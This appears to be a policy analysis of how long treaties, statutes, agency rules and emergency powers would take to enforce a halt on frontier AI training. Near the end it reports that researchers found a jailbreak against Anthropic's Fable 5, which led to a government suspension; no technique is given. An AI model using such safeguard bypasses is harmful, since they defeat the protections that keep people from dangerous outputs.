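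If China expects a halt to last only until the next US election, it might refuse to dismantle anything in return, or might continue some research secretly in case the United States withdrew. An agreement that Congress has approved would be harder for the United States to abandon. Congress could use a single bill to approve the agreement and give regulators the power to enforce it, as it does with trade agreements.

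The US government has to decide early if it wants to use an executive agreement instead of a treaty. Kelley and Pevehouse found that American officials usually settle an agreement's legal form when negotiations begin and don't change it midway. A president whose halt treaty is stuck in the Senate therefore probably couldn't bring it into force by converting it to an executive agreement.

### Provisional application

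States can also apply all or part of a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force, if the treaty says so or they agree to this in some other way (Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, Article 25). The Arms Trade Treaty, adopted in 2013, includes such a clause, and the UN Treaty Collection lists the states that have used it. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally for more than 40 years.

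In a halt treaty, the two countries could agree to stop the largest training runs on the day of signature and leave slower parts, such as permanent inspection bodies, until ratification. The halt would then begin without the months or years needed to collect ratifications, or the waiting period before the treaty enters into force. This would also protect the halt against a third country that delayed ratification to extract concessions.

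Applying a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force, does not shorten the negotiations. It also gives less assurance than ratification, because a state can normally end it by telling the others that it no longer intends to join. If domestic law gives a government no power to stop private AI training, promising to apply the treaty provisionally does not create that power.

### Adding the delays together

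The next table combines Guest's interval for the talks with three different delays after signature. The fast case assumes provisional application on the day of signature. The middle case uses the median delay for the 21 agreements on KEI's list that don't concern intellectual property, and the slow case uses the delay for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
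| Risk awareness moment to signature | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| Signature to application or entry into force | 0 | 1.9 years | 4.3 years |
| Total | 2 years | 5.9 years | 12.3 years |

The fast and slow cases each combine two unusual delays, so both are less likely than Guest's interval alone implies. The delay has no upper limit, since states may never sign or ratify. Even the fast case is longer than the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' example, and it excludes the time needed to pass domestic laws or write detailed rules.

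If serious concern and talks both began in January 2029, then in the middle case the treaty would be signed in early 2033 and enter into force near the end of 2034. The next US presidential term ends in January 2033, so the president who negotiated the treaty might have to leave ratification to a successor. About two-thirds of the Senate's seats would also have come up for election since the talks began.

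## Passing the domestic law that binds companies

A halt treaty that has taken effect binds governments, but it may not yet bind companies. Some treaties become US law as soon as they take effect, while others first need a domestic statute, known as *implementing legislation*. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that American courts can't enforce the second kind until Congress passes that legislation.

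A halt would almost certainly need a statute. In the United States, prosecutors can't charge an executive with a crime that exists only in a treaty. Inspectors need legal authority to enter a private data centre, and only Congress can provide the money to pay them. In Britain, a treaty doesn't change anyone's legal duties until Parliament passes an Act.

### Two treaties that waited for Congress

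The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, days before it entered into force. The convention gave each member 30 days to declare its relevant chemical plants. The federal government could declare its own weapons stocks, but no law yet required private chemical companies to report their production or admit foreign inspectors. Congress took another 18 months to pass that law, and the Commerce Department took 14 more to publish the regulations.

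The Additional Protocol, which gives nuclear inspectors more information and wider access than an ordinary safeguards agreement, took longer still.

| Agreement | Step | Date | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | US signs | January 1993 | |
| | US ratifies | April 1997 | 51 |
| | Congress's statute becomes law | October 1998 | 18 |
| | Commerce Department publishes regulations | December 1999 | 14 |
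| Additional Protocol | US signs | June 1998 | |
| | Senate consents | March 2004 | 70 |
| | Congress's statute becomes law | December 2006 | 33 |
| | Protocol enters into force | January 2009 | 25 |

The law was nearly finished for 17 of the 18 months, so drafting doesn't explain the delay, which was partly due to a dispute about Iran. The Senate passed a bill to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention in May 1997, one month after ratification. The House then combined it with sanctions on foreign firms that helped Iran's missile programme, and President Bill Clinton vetoed the package in June 1998. Congress passed the chemical weapons text that October as part of a huge spending act.

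Congress also changed the terms in its statute, which lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. If Congress wrote the statute for an AI halt after ratification, it could add similar exemptions, perhaps for military systems, which China might see as a breach.

The US government finished the statute and the main regulations for the Additional Protocol before letting it enter into force. This avoided a period in which the United States had obligations it had no power to meet, but it meant the protocol bound nobody in the country for ten and a half years after signature.

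Congress had little reason to hurry with either agreement. The United States already had nuclear weapons and accepted the protocol largely to encourage other countries. A frightened Congress would probably move faster. Still, the domestic steps took 32 months after ratification for the chemical weapons treaty and 57 months after the Senate's consent for the protocol, while the whole accelerating takeoff in Chan and colleagues' example lasts 17 months. If a halt treaty entered into force near the end of 2034, a repeat of the chemical weapons delay would leave American companies unregulated until 2037.

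### How long ordinary laws take

It's hard to say how long Congress takes to pass a law. The usual measure runs from a bill's introduction to the president's signature, but every unfinished bill dies when a two-year Congress ends, and its sponsors have to start again. The measure also leaves out the time a proposal spent in earlier bills. The chemical weapons statute took 17 months to pass, but the measure counts only the three months between the introduction of the spending bill that eventually carried it and Clinton's signature.

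Three American statutes that created new supervision of an industry each took between five and eight months from introduction to signature: the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 on company accounts, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 on finance. All three followed a war or a scandal, and they are unusual in having passed at all, since only about one bill in fifty becomes law in a typical recent Congress. Narrow AI bills have stalled too. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that a bill letting victims of sexual deepfakes sue had passed the Senate in January but had got no further by August.

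In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the member governments must then agree on a text. Between 2014 and 2019, they agreed on the great majority of laws at first reading, and those laws took about 18 months on average. The EU's AI Act took more than twice as long.

| EU AI Act | Date | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
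| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| Duties begin for new general-purpose models | August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 |
| Duties begin for most high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 79 |
| Duties begin for high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 87 |

The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind of model a halt would target. Legislators added such rules after debate had begun, and ChatGPT appeared while they were still negotiating. AI can change so much before a law passes that the original text misses the main danger.

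Even now, the Act offers little help with a halt. Forkast, a trade outlet, reports that the EU has used its powers to demand information from more than 30 AI companies. The Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model and make its provider restrict it or withdraw it from the market. But the Act gives the Commission no express power to stop a training run, and a company could keep training a system it doesn't plan to release.

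The EU amended the AI Act in about eight months, although *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, had predicted that amending it would be difficult. The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in November 2025, and the change entered into force on July 27, 2026, days before many of those duties would have begun. The technical standards that companies needed weren't ready, so keeping the original dates would have caused trouble for everyone. EU institutions can therefore act quickly when a deadline forces them to, but in this case they were giving companies more time, which is much easier to agree on than making them stop.

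Illinois passed an AI law faster than Congress or the EU usually passes laws. Legislators announced Senate Bill 315 on May 13, 2026, and the governor signed it in July. According to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, the bill drew on similar laws in New York and California and passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, report on catastrophic risks and hire outside auditors.

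But the audits don't start until 2028, at least 17 months after the governor signed the law. The wait is reasonable because few firms know how to audit a frontier model and developers need time to prepare. Still, an activation lag that includes only the roughly two months it took to pass the law leaves out most of the delay.

### Why some laws pass in days

Legislatures can also act very fast. On September 15, 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The US Treasury then sent Congress a three-page proposal to spend up to $700 billion on troubled assets. The House rejected a much longer version on September 29 but approved one after the stock market fell sharply, and President George W. Bush signed it on October 3.

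The next table gives the time between a crisis and the resulting statute for this law and several others.

| Statute | Crisis | Days from crisis to law | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Banking Act, 1933 | Roosevelt takes office during a bank panic | 5 | Existing agencies |
| UK Coronavirus Act, 2020 | World Health Organization declares a pandemic | 14 | Existing agencies |
| US bank rescue, 2008 | Lehman Brothers fails | 18 | Existing agencies |
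| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | September 11 attacks | 45 | Existing agencies |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Enron files for bankruptcy | 240 | New audit regulator |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Atomic bombing of Hiroshima | 360 | New commission |
| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Lehman Brothers fails | 674 | New and existing agencies |

These laws passed quickly partly because officials already had drafts. Treasury officials had written a contingency plan for a bank rescue in April 2008, and British officials had prepared a bill for an influenza pandemic years before the coronavirus. The bank rescue was also faster because it mostly involved spending money. Treasury could start buying shares in banks that same month, without first learning how to supervise an unfamiliar industry. Congress dealt with supervision in the Dodd-Frank Act, almost two years after the same bankruptcy.

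Spending isn't the whole explanation, because the Emergency Banking Act restricted private businesses and Congress still passed it in a single day, before most House members had seen a printed copy. The act kept banks closed until officials allowed them to reopen. That was possible because federal examiners already inspected many banks and had some idea which were sound. The Coronavirus Act also let ministers close premises. Legislators seem able to stop an industry quickly if an agency already knows where the businesses are and how to check on them.

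No American agency yet knows where frontier training takes place. If Congress created an agency in advance to collect this information, an emergency statute could be only a few pages long. Without such an agency, Congress could still pass a ban in a week, but officials might not know which data centres to visit.

These laws also make emergency legislation look easier than it is, because people remember the crises in which legislators acted. A safety institute's finding about an unreleased model would be much easier to dispute than bank failures or hospitals filling up, which everyone could see. The AI Kill Switch Act, a response to the Hugging Face attack, was still a bill at the end of November. By then it had been in Congress longer than any of the four fastest statutes took to go from crisis to signature.

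### The British bill to prohibit superintelligence

On September 8, 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, using a procedure that lets ordinary members argue briefly for a new law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. The government refused, though it was considering narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

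Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first main debate, for November 13. Bills from ordinary members rarely become law because the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged this one unlikely to get much further. On November 30, Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could build itself without human control. He announced a cabinet committee on AI and a plan to seek an international agreement in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. His announcement fell well short of backing a ban.

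ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* shows how a domestic law might work with a conditional halt. The campaign group wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, as its *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains. The home secretary could issue an "emergency direction" once a dangerous skill in an AI system has reached, or is approaching, a level that threatens national security. The developer would have to stop the specified activity even if it had broken no rule. A direction could last six months, and the home secretary could renew it. Ignoring a direction could lead to up to two years in prison.

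The Act would come into force three months after royal assent, the monarch's formal approval. But it defines a dangerous skill partly as one that ministers have described in regulations, and it sets no deadline for writing them. The emergency power and the ban on automating AI research, which also relies on regulations, might therefore be unusable at first. The home secretary could issue a suspension notice sooner, but only against someone who had broken the law or was likely to, and whose work risked contributing to superintelligence.

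The draft also needs some repairs, and having it ready will save time only if other people have checked it before it is needed. Its penalty for companies that ignore safety precautions refers to section 13(7), which covers how often ministers must review their own risk assessment, instead of section 13(9), which contains the offence. Parliamentary lawyers could correct this in minutes, but in an emergency people might not notice the mistake until a company's lawyers did.

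Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, is more hopeful about speed. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argues that things can move very quickly once governments understand the danger, and points out that the 70 lawmakers spoke up three days after Jacob Coxon's warning. But signing a letter takes much less agreement than passing a law, and the government was still refusing at the end of November.

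### The American bills

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their ban on superintelligence as matching Senate and House bills on September 23 and 24, and each bill went to a committee. The House bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause would also cover modifying and fine-tuning such systems, so companies couldn't avoid the pause by switching from initial training to post-training. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could face 20 years in prison.

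Under the Sanders-Casar bill, companies would have to stay paused until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Any bureaucratic delay would therefore prolong the pause. Such delay usually leaves companies unregulated for longer, as when American companies stayed free of duties under the chemical weapons regulations while the Commerce Department was writing them.

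A statute for a conditional halt could borrow this idea. It could require training above a fixed threshold to stop on the day of the trigger and let the regulator decide later what may restart. The activation lag would then exclude the time needed to write detailed rules. But a slow or hostile administration could prolong the pause indefinitely by leaving jobs in the new department vacant, and that risk would give companies another reason to fight the bill.

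*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that only match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Some developers' systems might already meet that definition or come close, depending on which tasks a court chose. A broad definition would help officials act early, but it would also invite lawsuits over whether the ban applied.

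The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the proposal was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bills will expire when that Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will control the next Congress, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to reintroduce his bill.

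The votes will still be hard to find. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democrats in the House. If they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, a delaying tactic. Overriding a veto from President Trump would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks some AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but that a strong one would be hard to pass over a veto at current levels of concern.

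He suggests adding AI measures to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. The chemical weapons statute became law this way, and Congress passed the Additional Protocol statute as part of an act on nuclear trade with India that President Bush wanted. This approach is promising for reporting duties or a limited shutdown power. A ban on the main product of some of the country's most valuable companies would be harder to attach to a spending bill, and Trump could veto that bill too.

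### How China would enact a halt

China has fewer formal obstacles. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which approves important treaties, usually meets every two months. It normally considers a bill at three sessions, but it can pass one at a single session if there is broad agreement. The State Council, China's cabinet, can also issue regulations without a vote by the legislature.

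China had its domestic law ready before the United States did for both weapons agreements above. The State Council issued its rules on controlled chemicals in December 1995, 16 months before China ratified the chemical weapons treaty. China signed the Additional Protocol six months after the United States but brought it into force in March 2002, almost seven years before the United States did.

China has also regulated AI quickly. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and a revised version took effect that August. The revision exempted systems that companies develop but do not offer to the public, so a halt on internal training would need a new rule. The Standing Committee has shown that it can pass one quickly. In February 2020, about a month after the lockdown of Wuhan, it banned eating wild land animals, effective the same day.

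China's leaders could probably put a halt into domestic law within weeks if they agreed on it, and they could undo it almost as fast. An American negotiator might worry more about whether China would enforce the law than about when it would pass, because the law would restrain companies that the government was counting on to catch up with the United States.

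## Writing the agency rules

Legislators can keep a halt statute short by leaving the details to a regulator. Congress might order companies to stop dangerous training once the safety institutes make their finding, but a company can't obey until it knows whether its own training counts as dangerous. American agencies normally settle such questions through *notice-and-comment rulemaking*, in which the agency proposes a rule, takes public comments and issues a final version. The final rule binds companies much as a statute does.

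### What the regulator has to decide

Most halt proposals define dangerous training by a compute threshold, so the regulator has to say how to count compute. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Running at top speed, the chips would perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. If they average 40% of that speed, they actually perform 3.1 × 10²⁶. The training run would exceed a threshold of 5 × 10²⁶ only if the regulator counts compute at top speed.

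The rule also has to specify whether post-training and the compute used to generate artificial training data count toward the threshold, and when several short runs count as one. Otherwise a company could train a model almost to the threshold, save it and start a "new" run from there.

Developers should report their training runs, and cloud companies and data centre owners probably should too, since they can reveal runs that a developer hasn't reported. The regulator then has to decide which runs a halt order must stop and by when, what happens to the half-trained model, whether the chips may still be used to serve customers, and what proof the company must send.

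Companies also need a way to appeal. If an appeal suspends the order and takes 60 days, every company that appeals gets 60 more days of training. The halt should therefore stay in place during the appeal, and the hearing should be quick because a mistaken order could be very expensive.

The threshold will go out of date. If software improvements keep doubling training efficiency every 4.5 months, the same compute will achieve about six times as much after one year and 40 times as much after two. If a regulator took two years to lower the threshold, the new number would already be out of date when it took effect. It would be better to write the rule so that officials can lower the number quickly without repeating the whole rulemaking process.

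### The steps of a rulemaking

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the basic process, to which presidents, courts and later Congresses have added.

1. *Drafting.* Staff gather evidence, estimate costs and benefits, and write the proposal. This took a median of 1.7 years for the 16 rules in GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits the government for Congress.)
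2. *White House review.* A White House office checks significant drafts and generally has 90 days to do so. Center for Effective Government's *White House Role in Rulemaking Could Improve, Report Says* puts the typical review at 60 days, though some last 120 or longer. Independent agencies used to escape this review, but Trump extended it to them in 2025.
3. *Proposal.* The agency publishes its draft in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal.
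4. *Comments.* Anyone can respond, usually for 30 to 60 days.
5. *Final rule.* The agency answers the important comments, revises the draft and sends it back to the White House before publishing it.
6. *Effective date.* The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 for a major rule. Congress can still overturn it by passing a resolution, which the president can veto.
7. *Court challenge.* Companies can sue, often within 60 days. The rule stays in force during the case unless a court suspends it.

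Courts also strike down final rules that the proposal didn't adequately foreshadow. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce 2012) gives this as one reason agencies spend so long on drafting, since they need something close to the final rule before they propose it. If an AI regulator learned from the comments that its whole approach was out of date, it might have to publish a second proposal and take comments again.

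### How long rules take

In a 2009 study, GAO randomly selected 16 major or otherwise significant rules that four agencies had finished between January 2006 and May 2008. The rules took just over four years on average from the start of work to the final rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission took about a year for each of its four rules, while the Food and Drug Administration averaged seven years. The slowest rule, on drug labelling, took almost 14 years. (GAO's chart gives its total as 5.91 years, but the two stages add up to 13.91, which fits GAO's average.) GAO warned that the sample wasn't representative, and the starting dates were the agencies' best estimates.

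Workplace safety rules take longer still. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers all 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. They took from 15 months to 19 years, averaging seven years and nine months. The average leaves out standards that OSHA hadn't finished by 2010, such as one on silica dust, which it worked on from 1997 to 2016.

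Many legal scholars say that American rulemaking has "ossified", or become too slow and rigid to work properly. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) tested this on every notice-and-comment rule they could find from the Department of the Interior between 1950 and 1990. Rulemaking slowed after 1975, but the department still finished about 65% of rules within a year of the proposal and 90% within two. In a later study of all federal agencies, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Scholars laud rulemaking’s efficiency, noting it takes “remarkably little time”*, they found that rules took a median of 12 months and a mean of 18.

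Two other counts start when a rule first appears on the government's published agenda of planned rules. Both cover *economically significant* rules, generally those with an effect of at least $100 million a year. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* found a median of 401 days for 361 such rules issued between 2005 and 2014. The advocacy group Public Citizen found an average of about 2.5 years, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016).

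| Study | Count starts at | Time to final rule |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 16 significant rules | Start of work | Mean 4.3 years, median 3.4 |
| GAO, same 16 rules | Proposal | Mean 1.6 years, median 1.0 |
| GAO, 58 OSHA standards | First public sign of work | Mean 7.8 years |
| GAO, same 58 standards | Proposal | Mean 3.3 years |
| Yackee and Yackee, all agencies | Proposal | Mean 1.5 years, median 1.0 |
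| Cato Institute | First listing on agenda | Median 1.1 years |
| Public Citizen | First listing on agenda | Mean 2.5 years |

### Why the studies disagree

GAO's 16 rules took almost the same time as those in the Yackees' much larger sample when both are measured from the proposal. Most of the apparent conflict arises because the four-year figure is a mean that includes drafting, while the one-year figure is a median that leaves it out. A few very slow rules raise the mean a lot. In the Cato Institute's data, 46% of rules took less than a year, but about 11% took more than five years.

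Pierce objects that the Yackees also studied the wrong rules. Most rules are uncontroversial, and he thinks ossification affects only the hundred or so high-stakes rules each year. This seems to explain less than the missing drafting time does. When the Yackees looked only at rules important enough for White House review, half still finished within a year of the proposal, and about three-quarters within 30 months.

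Pierce estimates the missing time from a study of 90 air pollution rules, which took four years to propose and another 1.5 years to finish. He applies that ratio to the Interior Department and concludes that rules finished within two years of proposal took six to eight years in all. But there is little reason to expect a typical Interior rule to need as much preparation as a standard for toxic emissions. With the ratio from GAO's 16 rules, a rule finished a year after its proposal would take about 2.6 years in all.

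The choice of agency also matters in OSHA's case, because OSHA is slow even after it proposes a rule. It has to show that each standard is affordable and technically possible in every industry it covers, and its researchers can usually visit a workplace only if the employer agrees. Courts also demand more evidence from OSHA than from most agencies.

An AI regulator would deal with far fewer companies than OSHA does, but those companies could afford excellent lawyers and would dispute the science. A reasonable guess is that an ordinary halt rule would take two to four years from the start of work. The total delay would be longer if the regulator didn't start promptly. *Handmaidens of the Legislature* finds that agencies routinely take years, sometimes decades, to issue rules after Congress gives them the power.

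Deadlines and extra staff help agencies finish rules faster. Congress or a court set timetables for nine of the 58 OSHA standards, and those nine took an average of four years and seven months, compared with more than eight years for the rest. In the late 1990s, OSHA assigned nearly 50 full-time staff, instead of the usual five or so, to a rule about repetitive strain and similar injuries. It finished the rule within a year of proposing it but neglected other rules to do so, and Congress overturned it in 2001. OSHA's fastest standard, which took 15 months, set exposure limits for hundreds of chemicals at once. A court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA hadn't shown that each chemical posed a significant risk.

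### Skipping the comments

An agency may skip the proposal and comments if it has *good cause*, meaning that these steps would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It can then issue an *interim final rule*, which takes effect before the agency collects comments. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) found that agencies published no proposal for about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules between 2003 and 2010, most often citing good cause.

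Courts read the exception narrowly. In 2004, the federal appeals court in Washington accepted an immediate rule for revoking the licences of pilots whom officials considered a security threat. In 2012, the same court rejected an interim rule that let one struggling engine maker pay penalties instead of meeting a pollution limit, because only the company faced an emergency. A finding that AI is close to escaping control looks much more like the pilots' case. But courts are unsympathetic when an agency created the urgency by waiting, so a regulator that had ignored years of warnings might lose.

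OSHA has its own emergency power, which is a closer match for a halt. It can issue a temporary standard at once if workers face "grave danger" and the standard is necessary, but it must replace the standard with a permanent one within six months. Courts suspended or struck down all or part of five of the nine emergency standards OSHA issued between 1971 and 1983. OSHA estimated that six months under the last of them, on asbestos, would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court found this projection too uncertain to show grave danger. An AI regulator would find it even harder to show grave danger, because it would be projecting a kind of event that has never happened.

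By contrast, the mine safety agency issued five emergency standards after 1987, and nobody challenged any of them in court. GAO notes that the agency's inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year, so the agency knows its industry far better than OSHA can know millions of workplaces.

On November 5, 2021, during the pandemic, two agencies issued rules without taking comments first. OSHA ordered large employers to require vaccination or regular testing, and the agency that runs Medicare ordered hospitals and other providers to vaccinate their staff. On the same day in January 2022, the Supreme Court blocked OSHA's rule and allowed the other. It thought that Congress had probably not given OSHA such a broad power, but that Medicare's conditions for hospitals had long included infection control. This suggests that a clear statute would matter at least as much as a real emergency for rules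 that put a halt into effect.

Rules that carry out a halt treaty might also qualify for the exemption for military and foreign affairs functions. Courts have accepted it for import limits negotiated with other countries. They often ask whether taking comments would seriously harm foreign relations. In 2018 a federal appeals court rejected the exemption for new limits on asylum at the Mexican border. The government would have a good case for exempting a rule that carried out a promise to China to stop training on a particular date, but companies would reply that the rule mainly governed American businesses on American soil.

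A safer way to save time is to finish the rule in advance and have it apply only after the trigger. The United States did something similar for petrol rationing. Congress asked for a standby plan in 1975, and the House rejected the first version in 1979. A revised plan survived congressional review in 1980, but no president ever used it. The plan took almost five years to prepare, but companies and courts could examine it while there was still time to fix mistakes. A standby halt rule would need regular updates to its threshold, and a court might refuse to hear challenges until someone had to obey it.

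### What happened to the Commerce Department's AI rules

The closest American case so far is a set of AI rules from the Commerce Department. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered the department to collect reports from developers of the most powerful models. The department ran a pilot survey and proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. Companies would have reported every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters, including any they planned for the next six months. Companies would have had 30 days to answer the department's follow-up questions.

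The department took comments for only 30 days, but it hadn't issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Almost 15 months of work had produced no lasting duty to report, let alone a power to stop anyone. The Yackees' timings cover only proposals that became final, so they exclude failures like this one. About 12% of the Interior Department's later proposals never became final.

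A rule for cloud companies was delayed even longer. In January 2021, Trump ordered the department to propose, within 180 days, that these companies check the identity of foreign customers. The department published the proposal three years later, with an added duty to report foreign customers who trained powerful AI models, and still had not made it final when Biden left office.

Export rules take much less time to issue because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from notice and comment and from most ordinary court review. In January 2025, during Biden's last week in office, the department issued an interim final rule limiting exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most powerful closed models. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, and a rule allowing case-by-case approval took effect about five weeks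 later.

Export law covers chips, software and knowledge that go to foreigners, but it gives no general power to stop an American company from training a model at home. Five weeks from a president's decision to a binding rule would be excellent for a halt, but Congress would have to copy export law's exemption into a halt statute, which would take only a sentence or two.

A government can drop such a rule just as quickly. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of Biden's chip rule. Two days earlier, Trump's Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. China might therefore want the main duties in the statute, with only the technical details left to rules.

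### How the EU fills in its AI law

The European Commission can settle many details of an EU law through *implementing acts*. It drafts the text, usually publishes it for four weeks of feedback, and then puts it to a vote by a committee of member governments. The Commission can also adopt an urgent act that takes effect before the vote and lasts up to six months, but only if the underlying law provides for this. The AI Act refers only to the ordinary procedure.

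The Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models, currently 10²⁵ operations, through a *delegated act*. The Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. This is faster than most American rulemaking, but training efficiency can still improve by more than half in three months and more than double in six.

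The EU has relied on a code of practice for most of the practical detail. Independent experts began drafting it in September 2024 with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, missed a deadline in May 2025 and published it that July. The code took under ten months because it is voluntary. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, or show it another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission can make a code generally valid across the EU through an implementing act, but a halt would still need a legal duty that applied to companies that refused to sign.

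## Emergency powers and voluntary pauses

Treaties, statutes and rules usually take years, but governments and companies can sometimes stop an AI system without them. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most capable models less than five hours after the US government sent it a letter. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks. Such quick stops may make it seem unnecessary to spend years preparing a halt.

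### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to trusted partners that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that got past some of Fable's safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the jailbreak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11.

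| Time (US Eastern) | Event | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models | 4 hours before |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter | 0 |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline | Under 5 hours |
| June 26 | Commerce frees Mythos 5 for selected US organisations | 14 days |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls | 18 days |
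| July 1 | Anthropic restores access | 19 days |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the letter, and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the other times on June 12. Officials had also spent hours that morning trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. The company complied only when it received a legal order that threatened criminal and civil penalties.

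The shutdown came about a day after Jassy's call, but the government had been worried before then. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026).

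The suspension ended through negotiation. The June 26 letter let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 but didn't mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and provide staff to help test them, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). S&P Global calls the reversal partial, but Anthropic reports that Commerce lifted the controls on both models.

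It's not clear that there was much danger. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack, but David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak gave users something close to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if it was right, the government acted very quickly on something close to a false alarm.

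### What the letter could reach

Commerce used an *"is informed" letter*, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Commerce cited a regulation on exports that might help foreign military intelligence, and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public comment. Kessler said it also doesn't need the formal approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

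The letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could have access to the models, but it didn't order Anthropic to switch anything off. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a *deemed export* to that person's country, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees too. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. A company that could identify its American users might have kept serving them.

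None of this applies to a domestic training run, because a company that trains a model in the United States with American staff exports nothing. The June letter didn't stop Anthropic from training a successor to Fable, and the company's other models stayed online.

Export controls could still hinder a training run. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks they apply most clearly to a model's weights, since the weights are the technology itself. Controlling the weights would deny access to employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, which might slow the run. But the rest of the staff could continue, and Rozenshtein points out that the excluded employees might include the people needed to fix the problem. The government could also make a model less profitable by blocking foreign sales, but that would matter less to a company that wanted the model mainly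 for its own AI research.

The government's claim that using a model counts as an export is doubtful. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or code, and that the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't amount to releasing it. Commerce could reply that a rival might copy a model by training on its answers. However, the department's deemed-export rule exempts compiled software, even though engineers can recover some of the original code from it.

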